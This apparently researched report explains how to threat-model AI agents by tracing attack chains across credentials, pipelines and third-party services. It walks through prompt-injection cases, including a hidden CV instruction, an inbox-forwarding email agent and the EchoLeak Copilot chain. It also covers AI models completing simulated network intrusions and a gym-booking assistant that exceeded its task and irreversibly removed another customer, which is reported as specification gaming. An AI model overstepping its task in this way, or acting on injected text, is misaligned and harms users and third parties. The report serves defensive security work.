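# Threat modelling AI agents by tracing complete attack chains across identities, pipelines and third-party services

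## Agents, credentials and threat models

Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack a system and what would stop them, preferably before an attack happens. Software makers have done it systematically since the 1990s. AI agents have made one part of it, tracing attack chains, more pressing. Tracing a chain means following the whole sequence of steps from the first foothold to the thing worth protecting, through every account, automated process and outside supplier on the way. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results, and it often has access to several systems at once. An attacker who gains influence over an agent, or an agent that goes beyond what its user asked, can combine weaknesses that look minor separately into a serious attack. A weakness is anything an attacker can use, such as a software flaw, an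 exposed password, a permission broader than the job needs or a wrong setting.

### What a threat model contains

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto* (Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil et al., 2020) reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did the job well enough. In security terms, the team has to identify what it is protecting, from whom, how an attacker could reach it, and which defence is meant to stop them. For a payroll database, the answers might be the salary records, a curious employee, a shared password on the reporting server, and a separate login for each person. These answers depend on one another, since separate logins may be enough against the curious employee but do nothing against a criminal who has bought an administrator's password.

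The best-known method is STRIDE, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) gave Microsoft's developers in *The threats to our products*. It lists six types of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining more rights than one should have). Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) explain how to apply it in *Threat Modeling*. A team draws a diagram of the system's processes, its data stores, the flows between them, and the people and services outside, then asks which threats apply to each element. All six can apply to a process, while a data store is mainly exposed to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. The team addresses the threats it finds and repeats the exercise until it can accept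 those that remain.

This approach examines individual components thoroughly, but Hernan and colleagues conceded that they could not show that components which each resist a threat still resist it when combined, and that threats often appear only when systems are combined. They also advised readers not to get too caught up in tracing every follow-on consequence of a threat. That was sensible advice for a team with a product to ship, but an attack chain consists of those consequences. Kohnfelder and Garg had already noticed such chains in 1999, writing that in some attacks "one minor break-in leads to another". Analysts usually address this gap with attack trees and attack graphs, which map routes instead of components.

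### An ordinary agent system

Suppose a software company runs a support agent that reads customers' tickets, searches the company's internal documents for an answer, and replies. If the problem is a small bug, the agent also opens a code change, which is a proposed edit to the company's software.

An agent's language model only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions the surrounding software provides for tasks such as reading a ticket, running a search or proposing an edit. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the working cycle as planning a step, selecting a tool, running it and updating the agent's state, repeating until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input for the next step, so tickets, documents and error messages end up in the same stream of text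 as the company's own instructions.

Each tool also needs a credential to show another system that it is authorised to act. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a particular identity. The ticket system checks the token but usually cannot distinguish the agent from a thief using the same token. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

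A credential can also belong to a non-human identity, which is an account, role or key that software uses instead of a person. The support agent might have three of them, one for each system it works in. Or it might work under an employee's identity by delegation, where one identity gives another the right to act on its behalf. How to manage these identities is unsettled. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on distinguishing agents from people in access systems and tying an agent's actions to a particular user, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST. They asked reviewers, among other things, how to limit an agent to the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the replies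 and is still asking for comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term the US government now uses for AI).

The agent's code change goes through a pipeline before it reaches customers. A pipeline is an automated sequence that takes in data or code, processes it and passes on the result. This one builds, tests and releases the software, and it needs its own non-human identity with permission to change the live product. The agent therefore supplies input to a system that can change the live product, even though the agent has no access to that product itself.

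Much of the system runs on other companies' computers. The ticket system, the code host and the model may each be a third-party service that the company can configure but whose inner workings it cannot inspect. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, writes in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that agents observe and act largely through third-party services.

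Between these parts lie trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. Hernan and colleagues call it perhaps the most subjective element of the whole diagram, and their working definition is blunt: "you don't trust what's on the other side". For the support agent, the boundaries might look like this:

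| Part | Who runs it | What the agent can do there | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Outside supplier | Read and answer tickets | Text that any customer can write |
| Internal documents | The company | Search and read | Whatever staff have stored, perhaps including credentials |
| Code host | Outside supplier | Propose changes | The agent's edits, and other people's comments on them |
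| Release pipeline | The company | Nothing directly | Code that the agent proposed |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider two boundaries critical in systems of this type. The first is where outside content enters the model's input, as the support agent's tickets do every few minutes. They recommend treating this content as hostile. The second is where the model's output reaches software that will execute it. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted source of code and checking its output before anything runs.

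### The agent as target, carrier and attacker

The threat model depends on whether the agent is the target of an attack, is carrying someone else's attack, or is the attacker.

An agent is a target because of the credentials and data it holds. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, notes in the AI version of its entry on *Lateral Movement* that agents "commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts". The threat model resembles the one for any server that stores secrets, and the defences are similar, such as keys that expire quickly and permissions no wider than the job requires. The attacker may never interact with the language model. As the Australian Signals Directorate points out, someone who operates under a stolen agent identity bypasses the agent's behavioural guardrails, so even careful training to refuse harmful requests does not protect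 against this attack.

An agent becomes a carrier for an attack through prompt injection, in which text in its input makes it follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow the instruction. This is called indirect injection because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes something the system will later read. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model.

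Prompt injection is hard to prevent because of how language models work. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing inherent in that process separates instructions from data. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and in David C's view prompt injection may never be fully curable. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that many of the attacks found in testing may be repeats of the same one. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect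 Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents.

When the agent is a carrier, the attacker needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it, not a password or a software flaw in the usual sense. Every customer of the support agent can do this. What the attacker gains depends on the agent's tools. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email agent that reads a message from a stranger, follows the instructions hidden in it, collects sensitive mail from its user's inbox and forwards it to the attacker. An agent that could read mail but not send it would not have leaked anything by that route. David C tells designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to put the limits in ordinary software outside the model. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are a poor substitute because an attacker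 can reword an instruction in endless ways.

An agent can be the attacker in two situations. In the first, a person directs it against somebody else's system. The defender does not control the agent's training, permissions or logs, and faces an intruder much like a human one, except that it may work faster and on more targets at once. In the second, nobody intends an attack, but the agent goes beyond its legitimate task. For instance, it may exploit a loophole that satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose, which researchers call specification gaming.

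In a case reported in Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant whose user wanted gym classes made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve them beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the episode as specification gaming and advised having a human review and approve what such agents do, particularly when other people's services are involved. The harm was slight. In a more serious case in July 2026, an intrusion crossed from OpenAI's test environment into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is hard to say who the attacker is in such cases, because the gym's assistant was an outsider tampering with records from the gym's point of view but an overeager helper from the user's. A threat model for one's own agent therefore has to cover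 everything its access makes possible, including things nobody would ask it to do.

Official documents divide the subject in other ways. NIST's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) separates the novel risks of agents into hostile or poisoned data, models with deliberately planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), and uncompromised models that still threaten security. It sets aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. The Frontier Model Forum likewise separates criminals' use of agents from the security of agents that people deploy for benign ends. These divisions are reasonable for research, but a single attack can cross them. A criminal's agent could write the ticket that hijacks the support agent, and a faulty login check could supply the next step.

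### Unknown flaws and lateral movement

Some steps in an attack chain depend on a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker has not yet learned of or fixed. No update repairs it, and a scan for known flaws will not find it if nobody has reported it. Threat modellers cannot identify such a flaw in advance, but they can assume that a given component has one and trace what an attacker could reach from there.

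Lateral movement means using access to one system to gain access to another. MITRE's general catalogue of attack techniques describes intruders moving through several systems and accounts before they reach their target. They may install their own remote-access tools, or use legitimate credentials and the tools already on the network, which can be harder to notice. In the AI version of the catalogue, the places an intruder may move to include stores of trained models and the pipelines that train new ones.

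The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a hypothetical example in which a company adds a third-party scheduling component to its support agent without a thorough review and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component and can use sensitive account functions because the agent relies on stored permission decisions instead of checking each request. The company's agents are poorly separated, so the attacker then moves to those that handle billing and refunds, accesses data and manipulates payments. The attack chain links a compromised third-party component with excessive permissions, a misconfiguration in the company's own system, and weak separation between its agents.

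The support agent described earlier could also give an attacker a route to the live product. A ticket carries an injected instruction, which gives its author some control over the agent's searches and replies. One of the internal documents holds a credential for the release pipeline, which an engineer pasted there years ago. The pipeline's identity can alter the live product. These steps are an attack path while they are only possible, and an attack chain once somebody has taken or demonstrated them. The support department owns the agent, whoever wrote the document owns it, and the release engineers own the pipeline. Each of them, looking only at their own part, could fairly call the problem minor.

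## Why rating weaknesses one at a time misses combined attacks

Security teams usually judge whether a weakness is minor by its severity score. That score rates a single software flaw, and many of the weaknesses in an attack chain never get a score.

### What a severity score measures

A reported software flaw normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, its identifier in a public catalogue of known flaws. Most entries also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns the scoring system.

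People usually quote the Base score. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that it combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm would follow. An analyst records, for instance, whether an attacker can work over a network, needs an account, or needs a user to do something. The analyst then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how these answers become a number. FIRST's working group sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets, and an algorithm normally used to rank chess players turned those comparisons into an order from least to most severe. The score therefore reflects expert opinion on which flaws are worse, not the probability that a flaw will cause a breach.

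FIRST says that the Base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Threat metrics can adjust the score for whether attackers are already using the flaw, and Environmental metrics can adjust it for the particular system the flaw is in. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, adding both moves the score from worst-case severity towards an estimate of risk. But each organisation has to add them itself. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only Base scores.

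Many teams set repair deadlines by score. Pautov, in *CVSS v4.0 The Practical Field Guide*, gives a typical schedule:

| Score | Label | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0–10.0 | Critical | 24 to 72 hours |
| 7.0–8.9 | High | 30 days |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | 90 days |
| 0.1–3.9 | Low | Next maintenance cycle |

A team with hundreds of open flaws needs some rule like this, but under this one a medium flaw can stay open for three months even if an attacker could use it to complete a route to the payroll database.

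### Weaknesses without a score

CVSS rates flaws in software. If an engineer pastes a password into an internal document, there is no software flaw to fix, so nobody opens a CVE entry. The same is true if an account has permission to change every server when it needs to change only one, because the software is working as its maker intended.

Severity scores account for some wrong settings but not others. FIRST's *User Guide* for the previous version, CVSS 3.1, tells analysts to assume whatever reasonable configuration an attack requires. Switching off a security feature, or using a setting the maker has warned against, does not count as reasonable. A company that has done either may be highly vulnerable to attack without any score reflecting it.

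In the support agent's case, the injected ticket, the pasted credential and the powerful pipeline identity would not normally have CVE numbers, so a scanner that looks only for known software flaws could report that the company has nothing to fix.

Even when a software flaw exposes a credential, the score leaves out much of what an attacker could do with it. FIRST gives the example of a web server that a stranger can trick into revealing the administrator's password. The analyst should count only the loss of confidentiality, because the stranger may not be able to reach anywhere to log in. If the same password leaks to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, the analyst should also count the damage an administrator could do, since that person can log in again as the administrator. This rule is fair for a score that has to serve every customer of a product, but an attacker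 inside a particular company can look for the login page and use the password there as the next step in the chain.

### Recorded and exploited flaws in 2026

More than twice as many flaws have been recorded in 2026 as in 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

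Attackers exploit very few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has held steady, so as the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. This fits Google's finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). For flaws that AI discovered, VulnCheck's figure in July was about 1%, and one of its researchers told Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that AI was for now helping research more than exploitation.

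These percentages are less exact than they look. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of recorded flaws without any change in what attackers do. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, therefore does not report exploited flaws as a share of recorded ones.

High scores are also a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. In *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, Heaton (2026) found evidence of exploitation for only 626 of 54,012 flaws that scored 9.0 or more (1.2%). Of the 1,733 flaws known to have been exploited, 188 scored below 7.0, so a company that fixed only flaws of 7.0 and above would have left them open. Heaton used current scores, which tend to rise after publication, so even more of the exploited flaws may have scored below 7.0 when they were first published.

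Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends setting priorities by exploitation data, exposure and business impact as well as by score. That would help with the 188 flaws, but it still ranks flaws individually. A list of exploited flaws does not show whether each one was the whole attack or one of several steps, and it leaves out leaked passwords and broad permissions.

### EchoLeak

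EchoLeak is an example of an attack chain that a component-by-component review can miss. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chat history. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract this material by emailing an employee. "Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to click on anything, only to keep using Copilot as usual.

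The email contained an indirect prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's own documents. The injected text made the model pick out sensitive information and include it in the answer. When the employee's application displayed that answer, it automatically sent the information out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace which safeguard failed at each stage:

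| Stage | Weakness | Whose system | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | A filter for prompt injection missed it | Microsoft's | Influence over Copilot's answer |
| Copilot adds internal data | Outside text and private data shared one input | Microsoft's, with the customer's data | Indirect access to that data |
| The model writes the answer | A check on outgoing links was incomplete | Microsoft's | A form in which data could leave |
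| The application displays it | A list of permitted destinations included a service that could pass requests on | Microsoft's | Delivery to an outside server |

Copilot leaked data through the display of its answers, which few people would think of as a tool. Because Copilot could not send email, a designer might have assumed it could not leak anything.

Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented it.

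Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, imagines a STRIDE review that checks a similar assistant one component at a time. The mailbox requires authentication and has limited access. The retrieval system filters what it fetches. Only authorised people can reach the model and its standing instructions, and the tools are on an approved list with permission checks. Every component passes, and Schneider writes that "if you STRIDE each component, an EchoLeak-style attack looks compliant".

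The result changes when the reviewer follows the path, which begins with a stranger's email and ends with private data on the stranger's server. Under STRIDE, this is information disclosure. The reviewer can see it only by asking what the email might cause several components later. Schneider has built a full method around such questions. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI similarly wrote that attack paths may not be apparent when people assess weaknesses separately.

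Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain and lists several safeguards that the team bypassed. Schneider therefore goes too far in writing that every step worked as designed and, in the slides *Every Component Passed Review*, that what went wrong "wasn't a bug". The link check, for example, was supposed to catch outside links but missed some. A reviewer who tested it, instead of just noting that it existed, might have found the gap.

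That reviewer would probably not have treated the gap as urgent. A link check that misses some links is a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous when a stranger can influence what the assistant writes, which depends on a different component. The original disclosure therefore corrects Schneider's description of the failure but supports the argument for following the attack path. The four passes are Schneider's reconstruction and do not show what Microsoft's reviewers examined or missed.

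The danger was also foreseeable. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, each of which combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Someone who knew this pattern could have looked for it in Copilot.

The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the whole EchoLeak chain under a single entry, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored it 9.3 (critical), while the NVD scored it 7.5 (high). Microsoft counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity, which the NVD did not. Pautov's schedule allows three days to fix it at the first rating and a month at the second. Microsoft and the NVD scored the chain only after Aim Labs had put it together, so their scores could not have helped anyone find it.

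### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A long chain can look safe because every step has to work. Suppose an attack has four steps, with invented chances of success of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four work is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%.

An agent can retry a failed attack with little effort, so a 2% chance of success per try can add up, even if a reviewer might reasonably decide that a 2% chance can wait. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.02, that chance passes one half at 35 tries and reaches about 98% at 200.

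That figure depends heavily on the tries being independent, and real tries are not. Suppose the fourth step needs a particular software flaw, and the 0.2 means that one system in five has it. If this system doesn't have the flaw, the fourth step fails on every try. The other three steps may still vary, perhaps because the model words its request differently each time. Together they succeed on one try in ten, so over 200 tries they are almost certain to work at least once. The overall chance is then about 20%, the same as the chance that the flaw exists. If all four steps depend on fixed facts about the system, repeated tries do not increase the chance of success.

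| What varies from one try to the next | Success on one try | At least one success in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 2% | 98% |
| The first three steps | 2% | 20% |
| None of them | 2% | 2% |

An estimate of a chain's likelihood therefore has to separate luck, which varies between attempts, from uncertainty about whether a flaw exists. An attacker can overcome bad luck by trying repeatedly, but only if the flaw exists, so removing a weakness completely is worth much more than making it harder to exploit. If a defender cuts the fourth step's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.02, an attacker with 200 independent tries still completes the chain about 33% of the time.

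Other departures from independence help the attacker. An agent that has obtained a password still has it if the next step fails. With the invented numbers, and assuming chance alone decides whether each attempt succeeds, an agent that restarts after every failure needs an average of 90 attempts at individual steps to finish the chain. One that keeps its progress needs an average of 2 + 2.5 + 2 + 5, or 11.5. An agent can also learn from a failure and switch to a different route, in which case a missing flaw blocks only one route.

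The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face showed this kind of persistence. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, notes that investigators reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days. Most did not advance the attack, but the agent dropped failed approaches, changed channels when blocked and returned to earlier leads. The figure counts individual actions, not runs through a complete chain, so it should not be used in the formula.

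Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attack. Suppose each independent try has a 2% chance of succeeding, and each failed try has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. Even with unlimited tries, the attacker succeeds before being caught only about 29% of the time. But an alarm ends an attack only if someone acts on it. Lorica reports that in the Hugging Face case, security systems surfaced warning signs but escalation was too slow.

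### Scoring chains, scoring agents and fixing one flaw

FIRST's guidance for CVSS already lets an analyst give a combined score to a chain, in which exploiting one flaw creates the conditions for exploiting another. In its example, one flaw lets a remote attacker without an account run code on a machine if a user interacts in some way, but does little direct harm. A second flaw does severe harm but requires an ordinary local account. The first flaw provides the access that the second requires, so the analyst scores the chain using the ease of attack from the first and the harm from the second, and lists the separate flaws and scores beside the result.

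FIRST's guidance on chaining answers the complaint that CVSS has to treat two linked flaws as two small problems. But chaining is not a formal metric, and somebody has to know which flaws connect before scoring them. Checking every combination by hand is impractical, since a list of 100 weaknesses contains 9,900 ordered pairs and more than 94 million ordered sequences of four. Most are impossible because one step does not lead to the next, and an attack graph is used to find the few that are possible. The guidance also concerns vulnerabilities, so it offers no obvious way to score a chain whose middle step is a password in a document.

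Another approach is to build a score for agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which supplements a CVSS score with factors such as how independently an agent acts and what tools it can use. This helps because a score that accounts for tools can distinguish a prompt injection in a chatbot that only answers questions from the same injection in an agent that can issue refunds.

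But a better score for each weakness does not show which weaknesses connect. If the support agent has wide access, the added factors would tend to raise the scores of all its weaknesses. The team would learn something useful, that the agent deserves attention, but not that one of the documents it searches contains the key to the release pipeline.

The most practical reply is that a defender can break a chain without understanding all of it, because every step is necessary and fixing any one stops the chain. In the arithmetic above, setting any of the four chances to zero makes the total zero. Teams that fix flaws by score must break many chains this way without knowing it, which is a good reason to keep using scores.

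Fixing one weakness stops an attacker only if there is no other way to complete the attack. Aim Labs found more than one way to complete the last stage of EchoLeak, so closing only one of them would have left Copilot leaking data. Fixing weaknesses by score also leaves in place the steps that have no score, which may be the easiest to remove. The support agent's company could break the attack chain in an afternoon by revoking the credential in the old document, but that credential would not appear in a list of CVEs.

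## What tests and investigations show about agents combining weaknesses

To complete an attack chain, an agent has to use what it gains from each step to take the next, often over several hours. No AI model had completed a full chain on the British government's simulated company network until April 2026. By December, two models had broken into a significantly harder network in every run they completed. There is less evidence from real networks, and it comes mostly from companies with a stake in the findings.

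### AISI's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Testers give a model a goal and tools, then leave it to plan the attack, carry out the steps and recover from failures. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of these ranges. A complete attack takes 32 steps in The Last Ones, a corporate network, and seven in Cooling Tower, an industrial control system.

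The researchers compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use added about the same amount of progress. They saw no sign of this levelling off, so an attacker who could not finish the chain with a small amount of computing power might get further just by using more.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI later reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended. The model started with access to them, so neither test covered breaking in.

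Mythos Preview was better at single tasks than at chains. On AISI's self-contained hacking exercises, it succeeded in every attempt at the six that would take a human expert more than eight hours. It failed four of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, even though AISI allowed far more computing there.

AISI then built Zero Energy with input from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a route for the model to find in the earlier ranges, but it left none in this one. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had found routes anyway, without human help.

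| Range | Deliberate route | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

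*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a successful run was about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. According to AISI, both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The result is uncomfortable for threat modellers because Zero Energy's design had already been through threat modelling and an expert security review. A wrong setting partly explains the result. It gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI therefore treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold, and plans to test breaking in separately.

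GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but at 95% confidence its true success rate on this network could be as low as 78%. All the runs took place on one network, Zero Energy, so they measure how reliably the model finds a route through it, not how many other networks have one. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

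AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same results.

### ExploitGym

A single step in an attack chain can take hours of work. An attacker who finds an input that crashes a program still has much to do before they can use the crash to take control of the computer. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do that work.

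ExploitGym has 898 tasks based on real, already known software flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's browser software that runs code from web pages, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an attack that uses the flaw to run code with rights it should not have. People choose the flaw but give no help once the agent starts.

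Each target holds a secret that an agent can reach only by running unauthorised code. To succeed, the agent must retrieve the secret, and a second AI agent must confirm from the record of the run that the attack used the intended flaw. Two of the researchers had judged 58 runs themselves. One AI judge agreed with them on all 58, and another agreed on 56.

The main results, from May 2026, are for software with its standard defences switched off. The researchers then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved:

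| Model | Got the secret by any flaw | Used the intended flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Standard defences stopped most of the attacks, including 71% of Mythos Preview's, so the defences are worth having even though none of them fixes the underlying flaw.

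The difference between the first two columns matters more for threat modelling. Mythos Preview got the secret through a flaw other than the one it had been given in 69 of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. Less often, it concluded that the given flaw was useless and looked for others. Removing a component from the threat model once its known flaw has a fix therefore understates the risk, particularly for old software with many flaws.

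With six hours per task, the stronger model, Mythos Preview, was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Wang and colleagues gave each model only one attempt per task, so repeated attempts might have raised the scores.

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scores 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17.5%. The increase is large, though the two figures are directly comparable only if OpenAI used the same time limit and settings. noze also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a different test, ExploitBench, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Success on well-known flaws is thus a poor guide to success on recent ones, and perhaps a worse guide to success on unknown ones.

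ExploitGym does not test whether an agent can find a network, steal a credential and move between systems. Zero Energy tests more of that, but on a single network. Together they cover how difficult individual steps are and whether an agent can combine them, though no one has tested agents on ExploitGym's hundreds of flaws inside a cyber range. Unsolved ExploitGym tasks led to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

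### Tool calls that are harmless singly

In AISI's ranges and ExploitGym, the agent is the attacker. An agent can also carry out an attack chain for somebody else without any single step looking like an attack. Li and colleagues studied this in 2025 under the name STAC. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) summarises their finding that tools that seem innocent can form dangerous chains, which get an agent to do what its safety training should prevent.

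A check that approves each of the support agent's actions separately would allow it to search for the company's security procedures and to attach a file to a reply. Together, these actions could send the procedures to a stranger. To catch this, the check has to examine where the attachment came from and who will receive it.

The STAC result concerns how easily someone can steer an agent through a sequence of actions. Unlike the AISI tests, it isn't evidence that the agent would plan the sequence itself. That may not matter much to a carrier, because the attacker can supply the plan and needs only the agent's access. Deng and colleagues point out that the model's output may look harmless throughout, so a filter that reads only the final reply could miss the attack.

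### A real intrusion in under ten hours

Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which a person used AI agents to break into a company's network. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a chain that used more than 50 catalogued attack techniques but no novel zero-day:

| Stage | Weakness | Whose system | What the attacker gained |
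|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A weakness in a public-facing application | The victim's | Access to the internal network |
| Search of source code | Passwords and tokens written into the code | The victim's | Access to further services |
| Secrets store | Exposed tokens that opened it | The victim's | Administrator credentials |
| Software pipeline | An application that ran unauthorised jobs | The victim's | Keys to cloud accounts |
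| AI services | Stolen keys that still worked | The victim's cloud account | Computing power for further moves |

Two of these five weaknesses are credentials left where an intruder could read them, and a third is a set of keys that nobody had revoked. None of these three would have a severity score. The attacker also tried to plant hidden access in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but a rule on the code repository blocked the change.

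The attack took less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human operators would have needed around two weeks. If that means ten eight-hour working days, the agents were about eight times as fast in working hours. In elapsed time they were more than 30 times as fast, which matters more to a security team because elapsed time determines how long it has to notice and respond.

In the breach Unit 42 describes, a person set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Specialised agents did the searching, shared what they found and adjusted the next steps. By Unit 42's own account, only the execution was autonomous, although its opening lines describe the whole breach that way. The case is good evidence that one person with agents can work at the pace of a team, but much weaker evidence that agents would have chosen this victim or these aims.

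Some of the evidence for the agents' role comes from the attacker, who described the methods during ransom negotiations. Unit 42 also found parallel calls to several AI models, structured notes that passed information between agents, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. The two-week figure is an estimate, and Unit 42 sells protection against this sort of attack. The under-ten-hour timeline does not depend on that estimate and is more useful to defenders. In another case, which Lorica cites from Google, an attacker went from compromising one cloud resource to running a mass credential theft campaign in under six hours.

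### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. They usually got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

The incidents began with tests set by people, so they are not evidence that a model would start an attack unprompted. They also add little to AISI's results as evidence of skill, because using an exposed credential does not require an exceptional model. They are more useful as evidence of where an attack path can start. A threat model of a security test should cover both the intended targets and any real system the AI model could reach from the test.

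### Networks with someone watching

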